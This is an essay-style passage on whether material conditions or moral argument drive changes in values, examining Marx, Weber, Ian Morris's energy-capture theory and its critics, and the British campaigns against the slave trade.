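# What Changes a Society's Values: Material Conditions or Moral Argument

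## The two explanations and how to test them

For most of recorded history, people in most societies took slavery to be a normal and necessary part of life. It lost that acceptance in little more than a century. Quakers in Philadelphia founded the first antislavery society in 1775, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, and Vermont banned slavery in its constitution two years later. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807, and in 1888 Brazil became the last country in the New World to abolish slavery. Today slavery is illegal everywhere and survives only in secret.

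Scholars explain this reversal in two main ways, and they have the same disagreement about footbinding in China, women's work and marriage, and attitudes to same-sex relationships. On the material explanation, people's moral opinions changed because their way of life did. Once societies had machines, fossil fuels and wage labour, they could do without slavery and came to see that it was wrong. The historian Eric Williams made the best-known argument of this kind in 1944, attributing British abolition to changes in the empire's economy. Ian Morris has since built a general theory based on how societies capture energy. On the rival explanation, opinions changed because people argued, preached and petitioned until others agreed with them.

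Historians have long disagreed about this. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) rejected both of the usual explanations, economic forces and middle-class humanitarian feeling, and looked instead at how the American Revolution unsettled British ideas of empire and nation. William Palmer's *How Ideology Works* (2009), published sixty-five years after Williams, proposed yet another account of what ideas did in early British abolitionism. The disagreement persists partly because "the economy did it" and "the arguments did it" each cover several claims that need different evidence.

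### What counts as a change of values

A value is a shared view of what is right, wrong, admirable or owed. People show their values in their stated opinions, their laws and their behavior. Material conditions are the ways a society gets its energy, food and wealth, along with the technology, work, security and incentives that follow from them.

Moral argument, which is narrower than persuasion, means giving reasons why a practice is right or wrong. Paying people to stop, forcing them to stop, introducing them to the victims, or telling them that respectable nations look down on them may all change a value, but none of these is moral argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that many people believed the slave trade and footbinding were immoral long before either ended, and that collective shame and honour finally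 gave reform its momentum. If Appiah is right, a good part of the change that seems to come from moral argument had another cause. But an appeal to honour usually includes a moral argument, since a nation can hardly feel ashamed of a practice in which it sees nothing wrong.

Lock-in is a state in which a set of values or institutions becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Some writers prefer a looser definition, such as one collected in *What is lock-in?* that requires only that some property of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. This would include a value that lasts simply because everyone keeps agreeing with it.

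Opinion, law and behaviour often diverge, so a historian has to say which of them changed. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book, Brown mainly emphasises the gap between opinion and behaviour. Many eighteenth-century Britons who learned about the slave trade were horrified by it and then did nothing. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters. This makes sense only if both sides thought slavery was wrong, yet very little changed in the short term. Brown thinks people who act on their ethical views are the exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives factory farming as a present-day example. Many people in Western countries now find it hard to justify, but most of them still buy the products.

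Legal change can also stall after a first step. Most of the British campaigners expected slavery itself to decline once the trade ended. It did not, and by Brown's account activists did not begin to seek freedom for people already enslaved until about ten years after 1807. Britain's turn against slavery can therefore be given several dates, decades apart, and the choice affects the dispute over causes. A historian who dates the change by opinion will tend to find arguments at the start, while one who dates it by law will find that a good deal of economics and politics had already intervened.

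### Four causal models

The simplest material position, which can be called the mirror model, is that values merely reflect conditions. If the way a society produces things changes, its moral opinions will follow, whoever voices them. Karl Marx gave the classic statement of this view in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He argued that the relations of production, roughly who owns what and who works for whom, suit the stage of development of a society's productive forces, meaning its technology and resources. Together these relations form the society's economic structure, which later writers call the base. The base supports a superstructure of law and politics, with forms of consciousness to match. In time the productive forces outgrow the property relations, which begin to hinder them after having helped them develop. A period of social revolution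 then begins, and sooner or later the whole superstructure changes too. Marx summarized his view by saying that it is people's "social existence that determines their consciousness".

Marx also claimed that humanity takes up only the problems it can solve, because a problem comes into view only when the material means of solving it exist or are at least forming. If so, it is no coincidence that abolitionists appeared when they did. The preface is a little less dismissive of ideas than its reputation suggests. Marx described law, religion, art and philosophy as the forms in which people become aware of the underlying conflict and fight it out. He still insisted that historians should explain those ideas by the economic conflict, just as one does not judge a man by what he thinks of himself. But if people fight in moral terms, it is fair to ask whether the quality of their arguments ever affects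 how long the fight lasts.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the most famous reply, in his work on the world religions in the early twentieth century. Weber agreed that interests drive what people do, and he included "ideal" interests, such as salvation, as well as material ones. But he said that ideas shape people's picture of the world, and that this picture has often worked like a railway switchman, determining the track along which interests push the train. For example, many people who suffer want to be saved. Someone who believes in endless rebirth will want to escape the cycle, while someone who expects a Messiah will want a just kingdom on earth, and the two will live quite differently as a result.

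Weber also distinguished the origin of an idea from its adoption. He observed that prophets did not usually come from the oppressed classes or take most of their teaching from those classes' outlook. Religions of redemption nonetheless took lasting hold mainly among the less fortunate, who needed them more. This is close to the selection model, in which ideas arise for other reasons and material conditions determine which ones spread. An idea spreads if the people who hold it grow in number, defeat their rivals or attract imitators, a process called cultural selection. Weber also thought that religious ideas, once established, could reshape economic life, which this model does not require.

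The affordability model holds that material conditions make people able to reflect on their values, and moral arguments then change those values. People who fear hunger or attack have little sympathy for strangers, and people who cannot imagine their economy without a practice rarely ask whether it is wrong. Once that fear and dependence are gone, people can consider arguments they could not consider before. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell hold a view of this sort, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to British abolition, noting that Britons of the period were richer and safer than their ancestors and that a free press helped spread literacy and criticism of slavery. Comfort is plainly not enough by itself, though. Brown compares slavery with eating meat. Modern food systems could nourish people without killing animals, but he thinks most people know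 the killing is cruel and carry on because everyone does it.

Selection and affordability are easy to confuse because both require a material change and a new idea, but they differ in why the idea succeeds. Under selection, it succeeds because it suits the people who hold it, and the quality of the reasoning behind it may be irrelevant. Under affordability, people adopt the idea because they have considered the reasons for it and find them good.

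The other explanation is that moral argument is an independent cause. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, credits reasoning with much of the historical move away from tribal morality, because a person who reasons consistently finds it hard to go on treating his own group's interests as special. Arguments still need some material conditions, such as a way to print pamphlets. But on this view, two societies with the same material conditions would end up with different values if people pressed the argument in only one of them. An obvious objection is that people often use reasoning to defend what they already believe. Some defenders of reason reply that groups reason better than individuals because their members have to answer each other's objections.

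### Ultimate and proximate causes

An ultimate cause is the underlying condition that makes a change likely. A proximate cause is the immediate process that brings it about. If a dropped match starts a forest fire during a drought, the drought is the ultimate cause and the match is the proximate one.

After the Seven Years' War, leading settlers in the North American colonies, from Massachusetts to Virginia, tried to restrict or stop the import of slaves. Growing antislavery opinion played a part. But births already outnumbered deaths among the enslaved population, so most of these colonies hardly needed new arrivals, and settlers had long wanted to control who entered. Without those conditions, the moral case would have carried much less weight.

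This is why the selection and affordability models leave room for argument. Both trace the change to a material condition, but in both someone must still supply the idea or the reasons. A scholar who finds an economic cause of abolition has therefore refuted the claim that argument was sufficient, but has not shown that argument had no effect. Argument may also affect the timing and form of a change that was likely to come anyway. Brown suggests that if Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the most important figure in the English movement, had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. Timing matters too, because eighty-one years separate the British act of 1807 from abolition in Brazil, and several generations of people lived and died as slaves in between.

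The word "ultimate" can mislead because it sounds like "more important". Which cause counts as ultimate also depends on how far back one traces the causes. Material conditions have causes too, and some of those are ideas. Turgot and Condorcet, two French Enlightenment writers, held that progress in philosophy was the most basic condition of progress in science. On that view, a material change such as the steam engine would itself have depended on ideas.

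### Five tests

No single observation can separate the four models, but five questions put to the same case can narrow the choice a good deal.

1. Which came first? If the material change came before the change of value, the material explanations survive. If opinion turned while the old conditions were still in full force, the mirror model is in trouble. Brown points out that the movement against the British slave trade arose when the trade was at its height, in the middle of a flourishing commerce. The test is weaker than it looks, because conditions can work slowly and because something material was always changing in eighteenth-century Britain. A historian who wants an earlier economic cause will generally find one, so the material explanation has to name the relevant condition in advance.

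2. Did like conditions produce unlike values? Two societies with similar economies and opposite views of the same practice would be hard to explain on the mirror model, and easy on Weber's picture of a switch between tracks. The difficulty is finding societies that did not influence each other. Brown believes that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, and that the governments of Portugal, France and the Netherlands ended their slave trades under British diplomatic or military pressure. If he is right, the many abolitions of the nineteenth century are closer to one case than to a dozen, and their agreement says little about what their economies had in common.

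3. Did the same argument fail under other conditions? Where people made an argument for centuries without effect and it then succeeded, something besides the argument must have changed. Duelling is an example. A review of Appiah's work in The New York Review of Books notes that the traditional moral and legal objections to duelling gained new force from changes in social class and public opinion. An earlier failure shows that an argument was not sufficient. It does not show that the later success could have happened without it. One also has to check that the argument really was the same. Defenders of slavery had long claimed that captives in a just war owed their lives to their captors, who could have killed them, and by Brown's account critics made this look ridiculous only in the second half of the eighteenth century.

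4. Did those who changed pay for it? If the reformers grew richer from the reform, interest alone may explain it. A real sacrifice is better evidence for argument, and a sacrifice that was real but bearable is what the affordability model would lead one to expect. The essay on abolition in The New York Review of Books takes New World slavery to have been productive and profitable, and cites the historian Seymour Drescher, who called Britain's abolition of its slave trade "econocide". Two cautions apply. The people who voted for a reform may not have been the people who bore its cost, and reformers can collect rewards other than money. Clarkson was 23 or 24 when the movement began and, Brown says, expected to make his name by it. In Brown's judgment every abolitionist except the Quaker Anthony Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to him, which did not make any of them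 insincere.

5. Did the value outlive its conditions? On the mirror model a value should fade once the conditions behind it have gone. A value that lasts through a long reversal, such as a collapse in wealth or security, must have some other support. This is probably the most telling of the five tests and the hardest to run, since few modern societies have gone materially backwards for long. Survival would not prove that reasons were the support, either. Laws, schools, habit and foreign pressure can all keep a value in place after people have forgotten the case for it.

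The question has become practical because AI may come to settle how societies get their food, wealth and security. If values only follow such conditions, the values people hold at that point could stay fixed for a very long time.

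## Ian Morris on foraging, farming and fossil-fuel values

The most ambitious recent version of the material explanation comes from Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian of ancient Greece at Stanford University. He presented it in two lectures at Princeton in 2012 and published it as a book, *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, in 2015. Morris argues that human societies have had three broad systems of values over the past twenty thousand years. Each system goes with a way of organising society, which in turn goes with a way of getting energy: gathering and hunting wild food, raising domesticated plants and animals, or burning coal, oil and gas.

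Morris opens the book with a story from his first dig in Greece, in 1982, near a farming village called Assiros. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a bulging sack. One of the students asked him why she wasn't riding, and he said that she didn't have a donkey. The students came from Birmingham and found this selfish, while the old man apparently found the question simple-minded. On Morris's theory he held the values of a farming society and they held those of a fossil-fuel one. (Morris admits that the man may have been having a joke at their expense.)

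Morris's theory covers fewer values than the title suggests. He looks only at attitudes to violence and to political, economic and gender hierarchy. He suspects that other values would show the same pattern, and he invites critics to treat any that don't as evidence against his theory.

### The energy figures

Energy capture includes food, animal feed, firewood, building materials and fuel for machines. An adult needs only about 2,000 to 2,700 kilocalories of food a day, so most of the energy in any farming or industrial society goes to other uses. Morris (2010) estimates in *Social Development* that hunter-gatherers near the end of the Ice Age captured about 4,000 kilocalories per person per day. The figure reaches 6,000 by 8000 BCE, when farming was beginning in the Middle East, and 31,000 in the Roman Empire at its height. It falls to 25,000 in the early Middle Ages, recovers to 38,000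 by 1800, and rises to 92,000 in 1900 and 230,000 in 2000.

These numbers describe what Morris calls the Western core, the most developed part of the West at each date. He places it in the area between Iraq, Egypt and Greece for most of history, and in the United States by 2000. A typical person in most centuries had less than these peak figures.

| | Foragers (to about 8000 BCE) | Farmers (to about 1800 CE) | Fossil-fuel users (since about 1800) |
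|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture in the Western core, kilocalories per person per day | 4,000 to 6,000 | 6,000 to 38,000 | 38,000 to 230,000 |
| Political hierarchy | Bad: people put a self-important man in his place | Good: rulers stand above others by right | Bad: people favour democracy |
| Economic hierarchy | Bad | Good | Mostly bad |
| Gender hierarchy | Mostly bad | Good: wives should obey husbands | Bad |
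| Violence | Quite tolerant | Less tolerant | Very intolerant |

The entries are tendencies, and the middle column covers an enormous range of people. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, quotes Morris's definition of farmers as "pretty much everyone who lived in the ten thousand years before AD 1800".

Morris acknowledges that his older figures are rough. Reliable statistics for the West begin only in the early nineteenth century. For earlier periods he combines archaeology, scattered texts and comparisons with better-documented societies, a method that he says "calls for constant guesswork". For Rome, other historians' estimates of national income come to between 7,400 and 12,600 kilocalories per person per working day, less than half his number. Morris answers that those estimates average Italy with poorer provinces and badly undercount firewood, building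 materials and similar goods. This is plausible, but the gap is large.

Morris also takes some comfort from estimates of energy use that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 without giving sources. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) reports that his own attempts to improve on Cook's guesses kept ending up close to them. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because in *Social Development* Morris describes using Cook's figures as his starting points.

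Even if Morris's figures are about right, they make it hard to believe that the quantity of energy alone drives values. Between 8000 BCE and 1800, energy capture in the core rose more than sixfold, yet on Morris's account people kept the same broad system of values throughout. In 1800 energy capture was only about a fifth above the Roman level, and by his breakdown fossil fuels supplied about 7,000 of the 38,000 kilocalories. Nearly all of the modern rise therefore came after Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807. If the theory is right, values must depend on how people got their energy and the kind of society they built to get it.

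### How each way of getting energy favoured its values

Foragers have to keep moving to follow ripening plants and migrating animals. They can own little more than they can carry, so they have little wealth to divide unequally. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli 2016), summarising Morris's book, notes that members of a band who feel put upon can also leave and set up camp elsewhere, so a domineering leader may lose his followers. Under these conditions, a band that shared food and mocked its would-be chiefs would hold together and feed itself better than one that tried to support a king.

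The fall in violent death needs a separate explanation. In a podcast interview, *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris says it was overwhelmingly due to strong governments, an idea he takes from Thomas Hobbes. Rulers want peasants to plough their fields and pay their taxes, so they punish violence that would stop them, such as burning down a neighbour's farm. Foragers had no such rulers, so a man with a grievance often had to settle it himself.

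Farming reverses most of this. Farmers stay near their crops and cannot easily walk away from a bully. They can store wealth and pass it on. As their numbers grow, they need things that no single family can provide, such as irrigation, roads, ports and an army. Morris accepts that people could have organised this work in many ways, but putting some people in charge of others won repeatedly. Societies that thought this right and natural did it more successfully than societies that resented it.

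Morris gives a similar account of the position of women. Average live births per woman rose from a little over four among foragers to close to seven under intensive farming. Grain needs threshing and grinding, and a permanent house needs far more cleaning than a temporary camp. Somebody had to do this work near the babies, and almost every farming society that historians can document gave it to women and left affairs outside the home to men. Morris allows for exceptions, as in much of Africa, where land was plentiful, people worked it with hoes, and women did a large share of the farming. Economists have since studied this contrast through the history of the plough.

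Morris starts his account of fossil-fuel values with Atlantic trade, which was making north-western Europe richer by 1600, before fossil fuels came into wide use. Britain and the Netherlands gained the most. Some of the English credited God for their success, while others credited a parliament in which the men who paid for the state's projects, or at least a quarter to a third of all men, had agreed to pay. When industry made new groups rich, giving them a say too looked like a good way to do even better. A fast-changing economy also gains from letting people try things, and a society that reserves the important jobs for the sons of gentlemen wastes a lot of talent. By the end of the nineteenth century, Morris says, anyone who defended slavery or opposed votes for women was starting to look like a crackpot. This seems early for votes for women, which hardly any country had granted by 1900.

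The evidence for the first two stages is better than the evidence for the third because it comes from many separate cases. Foragers on different continents had little or no contact with one another and still tended to be egalitarian, and farmers in distant parts of the world independently developed societies with kings and obedient wives. Fossil-fuel values appeared first around the North Atlantic and spread from there through trade, empire and imitation, so they are close to being a single case. Brown's account raises the same difficulty for the many abolitions of slavery. Morris told Wiblin that the last three centuries offer very strong correlations but that scholars still have plenty of room to argue about the cause.

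### Does energy determine values?

In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Morris says that people are free to organise their society however they like, but that energy flows "set up the costs and benefits of any decision you make". In his view, people who choose well prosper, usually without knowing why, and those who choose badly suffer.

Morris illustrates this by comparing how two men might respond to an insult. A seventeenth-century English nobleman insulted by a young man in the street did well to draw his sword, because everyone he knew would despise him if he didn't. A Stanford professor who stabbed a rude student would lose everything. The two men face different rewards and punishments, so the professor need not be a gentler person to behave differently. Morris supposes that he himself would come to think much as medieval people did if he were dropped into the Middle Ages.

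Morris is less careful in the book, where he writes that a way of capturing energy dictates the form of social organisation and draws conclusions from the premise that "energy capture determines values". This strong wording fits what the previous section called the mirror model. His weaker claim about costs and benefits is a selection model, which is much easier to defend because it allows for exceptions. Morris's general view of history is that big forces make outcomes more or less likely. He thinks they made a great-power war increasingly likely after 1870, for instance, but did not determine that it would begin in the summer of 1914.

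The weaker claim is harder to refute. Athens and Sparta were both farming societies, and Morris points out that they differed widely in their politics, their economies and the position of their women. This should count against him under the second of the five tests, which looks for similar conditions with different values. He instead takes it as proof that people could experiment within limits, and says that those who strayed too far were punished. But unless he can say beforehand how far is too far, he can fit any outcome to his claim by placing the societies that survive within the limits and those that fail outside them.

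Wiblin questioned whether modern societies get punished at all. If Australia banned women from working, he said, it would become poorer, but nobody would invade it, so it could presumably carry on. Morris disagreed, saying that violence had always been a minority response to conflict and that competition takes many other forms. When Wiblin suggested that people see the wealth and pleasant experiences they are missing and mostly come round in the end, Morris accepted that description.

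### How fast selection can work

This answer makes the theory rely mainly on imitation rather than survival. The calculation below, which is an illustration and not part of Morris's work, shows why it has to.

In a hypothetical population, 1% of people hold some value. Their number grows 10% faster per generation than everyone else's because they have more surviving children. The example assumes that this advantage never changes, children always keep their parents' value, nobody converts or migrates, and a generation lasts 25 years.

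At the start there is 1 holder for every 99 non-holders. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1. For holders to reach 99% of the population the ratio has to become 99 to 1, so it has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of generations, *n*, is therefore given by

1.1ⁿ = 9,801, so *n* = ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96.

Ninety-six generations is about 2,400 years, which is slow by the standards of modern politics but quick compared with the ten thousand years of farming. Selection of this kind could easily have helped to spread farming values. If farming mothers had seven births and foraging mothers 4.2, and the same proportion of children survived in both groups, farmers would grow from 1% to 99% of the population in about 18 generations. Equal survival is a generous assumption, but Morris notes that only 10 to 20% of the DNA of people in the British Isles comes from the foragers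 who lived there before the farmers arrived, and the farmers presumably brought their values with them.

The fossil-fuel era has lasted only about eight generations. With a 10% advantage, a value that began at 1% would by now have reached roughly 2%. To get to 99% in that time its holders would have to grow by a factor of *r* more than everyone else in each generation, where

*r*⁸ = 9,801, so *r* ≈ 3.15.

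If other couples raised two children each, the holders would need to raise more than six, and their descendants would need to do the same for two hundred years. If the holders started as one million of a hundred million people, and the number of other people stayed constant, there would eventually be 9.8 billion holders. Nothing like this happened with the supporters of democracy or of women's rights.

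Differential population growth alone is therefore far too slow to explain modern changes in values. If some children abandon their parents' values, the spread is generally even slower, unless converts replace those children. Conquest can spread values faster than births can, but Morris agreed with Wiblin that modern values have spread widely without necessarily being imposed by force. The remaining explanation is that people change their minds, by imitation or persuasion.

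In his 2022 paper on prosperity, Morris explains why changing minds is so much faster. People inherit genes only from their parents, but they can take ideas from anyone. He adds that a larger community of learners, institutions for sharing ideas and a high regard for learning all speed the process up. In the same illustration, if holders and non-holders have equally large families, the ratio of holders to non-holders needs to rise by about 4.7% a year for the holders' share to go from 1% to 99% in two centuries. While the holders are still a small minority, every hundred of them need to win about five converts a year, which a modest religious sect could easily do.

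The arithmetic cannot show why people convert. They may copy neighbours who are doing well, or an argument may persuade them.

### Greek cities, herders and slaves

Morris gave four critics a chapter each in the book, including the classicist Richard Seaford. Ancient Greece, which Morris knows well, is an awkward case for the theory. The Greeks were farmers by his definition, yet in fifth-century Athens poor citizens voted on war and sat on juries, and Greek writers argued openly about who should rule. Seaford's title describes the belief that each age gets the thought it needs as an "ideology". In the Marxist tradition, that word suggests a belief that suits the people in power. The charge has some force, because masters and slaves living in the same age hardly need the same thoughts.

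Morris treats trading cities of this kind as exceptions that support his theory. According to Ranalli, he argues that Athens, and much later Venice and London, gained extra energy through maritime trade and so came to hold some modern values early. Some of his own data supports this argument. In *Social Development* Morris cites the historian Walter Scheidel's estimate that by the 320s BCE an Athenian man's daily wage would buy wheat containing between 33,500 and 40,000 kilocalories, which is extremely high for the ancient world. Most of the recorded wages are for soldiers and public officials, though, so they may not be typical.

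The same data also pose a difficulty for Morris. On Scheidel's method, wages in the city of Rome under the emperors ranged from under 16,000 to as much as 43,000 kilocalories a day. At the top of that range, Romans earned as much as Athenians but lived under an autocrat, so something other than the amount of energy must explain the political difference between the two cities.

Ranalli thinks a society of merchants gives people room for ambition, lets them rise, encourages free thinking, and wants laws that bind the powerful. Its values would therefore resemble those of an industrial society, however much energy it captured. He concludes that it is better to study social and economic organisation than energy, and that the quality and distribution of energy matter as well as its quantity, because it makes a difference whether a fuel is easy to carry and whether ordinary people can get it. This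 looks right, and it damages Morris's theory less than it first appears to, because Morris already puts social organisation between energy and values. But if organisation can vary this much while energy stays the same, then energy explains less than Morris claims. Ranalli's explanation is also still a material one, in that it starts from how people make their living.

Morris's theory also leaves out herders, who fit neither its foraging nor its farming category. Ranalli describes the values of the pastoral peoples who lived off their animals on the Eurasian grasslands as toughness, loyalty, honour and often belligerence. These peoples conquered farming societies in Egypt, Mesopotamia, Persia, India and China and became their ruling classes. As a result, many farming societies had at least two sets of values, and the warriors at the top liked violence and political hierarchy a good deal more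 than the peasants did. Morris acknowledges the omission but plays down its importance. A three-part scheme has to leave something out, but it is awkward for his theory that the taste for hierarchy in some farming states may have come partly from conquerors who were not farmers.

Slavery matters more here, since it is the standard example of a change in values. Morris calls it "functionally necessary" in farming societies and explains it by the fact that each additional farm worker added little to the harvest. Ranalli objects that many farming societies did without slavery, that such low returns are a reason to employ fewer people, and that slavery is fundamentally a relationship of power.

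Ranalli is surely right on the first point, and "necessary" was the wrong word. The second point is less decisive. If an extra worker produces very little, a landowner cannot offer a wage high enough to tempt a free peasant off his own plot, so force becomes the cheaper way to get labour. That would explain why landowners wanted slaves, but not why everyone else let them have slaves or thought they were entitled to them.

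### Where new values come from

Selection can only act on values that somebody already holds. In biology, random mutation supplies the variety. Ranalli objects that Morris has no equivalent, and so cannot explain how anyone came to believe in equality in a society that rewarded hierarchy, or the reverse. He suggests that human nature leads some people in any society to try to dominate and others to band together to stop them. He finds the second tendency in foragers' ridicule of arrogant young hunters, in peasant wars and in Enlightenment attacks on absolute monarchy.

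Morris offers something like a reply in the 2022 paper on prosperity. He says that cultural evolution differs from biological evolution because people generate new behaviour through decisions that are not random, so intention and agency are fundamental to it. This fills the gap but makes the theory less distinctively material. If people invent new values on purpose, their reasons for doing so become part of the explanation, and some of those reasons will be moral.

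Ranalli goes further and argues that values help to bring about material conditions. He credits some of Athens's dynamism to its relative equality, and he thinks the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment hastened the arrival of the industrial world that later rewarded it. Morris says something surprisingly close to this when Wiblin asks him how a person might improve the values of the future. He thinks Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were "dead right", and he describes their liberalism, which held that nobody should force his own truth on others, as one of the moral shifts that enabled modern industrial democracies to work. On this account, Bentham and Mill contributed to the conditions that Morris's theory uses to explain values like theirs.

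### Holding a value as true

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, another of the four critics, called her chapter *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015). Whether or not any values are eternal, people generally hold their own because they think them true, not useful, and this is a problem for Morris's theory, which explains values by their usefulness. A medieval peasant who obeyed the king believed that God had set the king over him, not that obedience was good for the harvest. If he had obeyed for the sake of the harvest, he would have had no reason to obey in a year when rebellion looked more profitable, and the value would have stopped serving the function Morris says it served.

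Morris can accept most of this. His own example of farming values is the belief that defying an anointed monarch offends God, and he says repeatedly that people choose what works "with no way to know what the right thing is". Birds evolved wings without understanding flight. Similarly, a belief could spread because it was useful, even though everyone who held it did so because they thought it was true.

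The reply works if the question is only how values spread, but it is less helpful to a reader of the book who is wondering what to think. Morris suggests that if he is right, philosophers who look for one perfect system of values are wasting their time, and people will replace their present values when energy changes again. The first claim does not follow. Economic incentives may explain why governments first paid for accurate maps of the sea, but the coastlines on those maps are still either right or wrong. A moral belief could likewise have a material cause and also be correct. To rule this out, Morris has to show that there is nothing for moral beliefs to be correct about, which he cannot do with a history of energy.

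Ranalli illustrates the same problem with an argument from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what kind of society people would choose if they did not know what position they would occupy in it. Morris claims that people choosing in this way would favour equality in a fossil-fuel society and hierarchy in a farming one. Ranalli answers that Morris confuses which society is likely to win with which society one would want to belong to. Rome's survival for centuries was no comfort to its slaves, and anyone who had to live in the ancient world without knowing their place in it might sensibly prefer the Essenes, a small egalitarian Jewish sect.

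Asked in effect whether his view is rather cynical, Morris said that he likes his values and would hate to be a different person, but doesn't think his excellence is entirely his own doing. His answer is honest, but it does little to resolve the difficulty, because someone can like a value without thinking it true.

### Explaining a value by what it does

These disputes rest on an older one about method. Saying that farmers valued hierarchy because it helped them farm means explaining a value by its effects. Philosophers call this functional explanation, and it seems puzzling because effects come after their causes, so next year's harvest cannot make people respect the king today.

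The best-known argument about functional explanation concerned Marx. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the claims in Marx's 1859 preface by reading them as functional explanations. On this reading, a society has the property relations it has because they help its productive forces grow, and it has the laws and politics it has because they keep those property relations stable. Before anyone passes a law, it is already true that such a law *would* have a stabilising effect. That fact explains the law, so the explanation doesn't require causes to run backwards in time.

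Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist broadly sympathetic to Marx, thought that this was not enough. Functional explanation is respectable in biology because natural selection provides a feedback loop. Hearts pump blood, animals with good hearts survive, and their offspring inherit good hearts. Elster wanted social scientists to show, in the same way, how an institution's benefits cause it to persist. Otherwise, they could claim that any institution that happened to benefit somebody existed for that purpose. Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals had certain features because those features were useful, since they kept finding such features where they would be useful. Elster worried that some third factor might be producing both the feature and the benefit.

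Morris meets both standards comparatively well for foragers and farmers. His pattern recurs in many unconnected places, as Cohen would ask. He also has the kind of loop Elster wanted, since groups with unhelpful values would have had fewer children and lost ground to their neighbours over thousands of years. His case for the fossil-fuel period is much weaker, because the pattern comes from one connected group of societies and the arithmetic rules out births as the loop. He needs to rely on imitation instead, and to explain what people were imitating and why.

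In his 2022 paper, Morris observes that historians can never see inside the heads of people in the past. He therefore falls back on an abstraction: the ideas that succeed in a given environment are those that most people there consider to be the greatest good. But an abolitionist could agree with that. If enough people come to think that ending slavery is the greatest good, and slavery ends, the formula holds whether moral argument or economic interest persuaded them.

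### Leisure for reflection

Wiblin put the rival account, the affordability model, to Morris by suggesting that fossil fuels may have given people the time and education to think about morality, and made them rich enough to act on their conclusions without giving up too much. Morris said there was "a very good chance that's right", and that it was the same theory as his own.

Morris thought that he and Wiblin agreed on the ultimate cause, the growth in available energy, and differed at most on the proximate one. He puts more emphasis on competition among people trying out different ideas to see what works, while others emphasise government action. He said that one could find a million pieces of evidence for reflection as the mechanism and a million against, and that nobody yet has a method for testing a competition theory against a theory in which people reason their way towards the truth.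 He was hopeful that someone would devise one.

The reflection and competition accounts have different implications. If reflection changed values, a society with plenty of energy but no one to argue for equality might have kept its old values indefinitely, whereas competition could have changed them without any argument. The accounts also differ on values that burden a society. Competition should eliminate such values, or at least limit their spread, while reflection could spread them among any people rich enough to bear the burden.

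## The abolition of the British slave trade and colonial slavery

Historians have tried to quantify both explanations of British abolition by estimating what slavery was worth when Britain gave it up and counting the people who asked Parliament to end it.

### The campaigns

Most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), but hardly anyone acted on this before the 1780s. Quakers acted first. Anthony Benezet of Philadelphia published a warning to Britain in 1767, and John Wesley, the leader of the Methodists, borrowed from it for his own pamphlet in 1774. Wesley wrote that if nobody could work the sugar islands without slaves, it would be better to leave them uncultivated for ever. Two American Quakers brought Parliament its first petition on the subject in 1783.

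In 1787 campaigners formed a committee in London to coordinate local groups. Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England, provided most of its money and organisation. They let Anglicans such as Thomas Clarkson and the MP William Wilberforce lead in public, because conservatives found Anglicans less alarming.

The committee relied mainly on petitions. In 1788 Parliament received 102 petitions against the slave trade with more than 60,000 signatures, and in 1791–92 it received 519 with about 390,000, or nearly a fifth of all adult men. An 1814 campaign for a worldwide ban collected 750,000 signatures. By 1833, when campaigners were demanding freedom for enslaved people, almost 1.5 million people signed, close to twice the number who could vote. One roll, nearly half a mile long, carried the names of 187,000 women.

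In 1791 William Fox published a pamphlet asking families to boycott West Indian sugar and rum. He calculated that a household using five pounds of sugar a week would save one person from slavery or murder by abstaining for 21 months. Clarkson guessed that 300,000 people took part. The boycott can hardly have hurt the planters, since a slave revolt that year in the French colony of Saint-Domingue crippled their largest competitor and drove up the price of sugar. But it gave people who couldn't vote, including the women who did most of the household shopping, a way to act against slavery.

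Parliament was slower to act. The House of Commons rejected a bill against the trade in 1791. It passed one in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. War with revolutionary France then made reform look dangerous, and six more bills narrowly failed between 1795 and 1805. In 1806 Parliament banned the trade to colonies captured from France, and in 1807 it banned the rest.

A second campaign, to free people already enslaved, began in 1823. The act of 1833 covered nearly 800,000 people but made them keep working for their owners as "apprentices" until another round of petitions ended that arrangement in 1838. The owners received £20 million in compensation, while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

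### Eric Williams and the decline of the sugar islands

Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from the plantations and the slave trade had paid for much of the Industrial Revolution, and that industrial Britain then had no more use for the plantations. After American independence, he said, the sugar islands had exhausted soil and growing debts, and only a protected British market kept them going while the rest of the economy moved towards free trade. He granted that the abolitionists were brilliant propagandists, but he maintained that a glut of sugar had forced the end of the trade in 1807 and that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation".

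In the most damaging reply, *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) argued that Britain gave up the slave trade when its slave colonies were at the height of their potential. The figures are hard to reconcile with decline. British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07.

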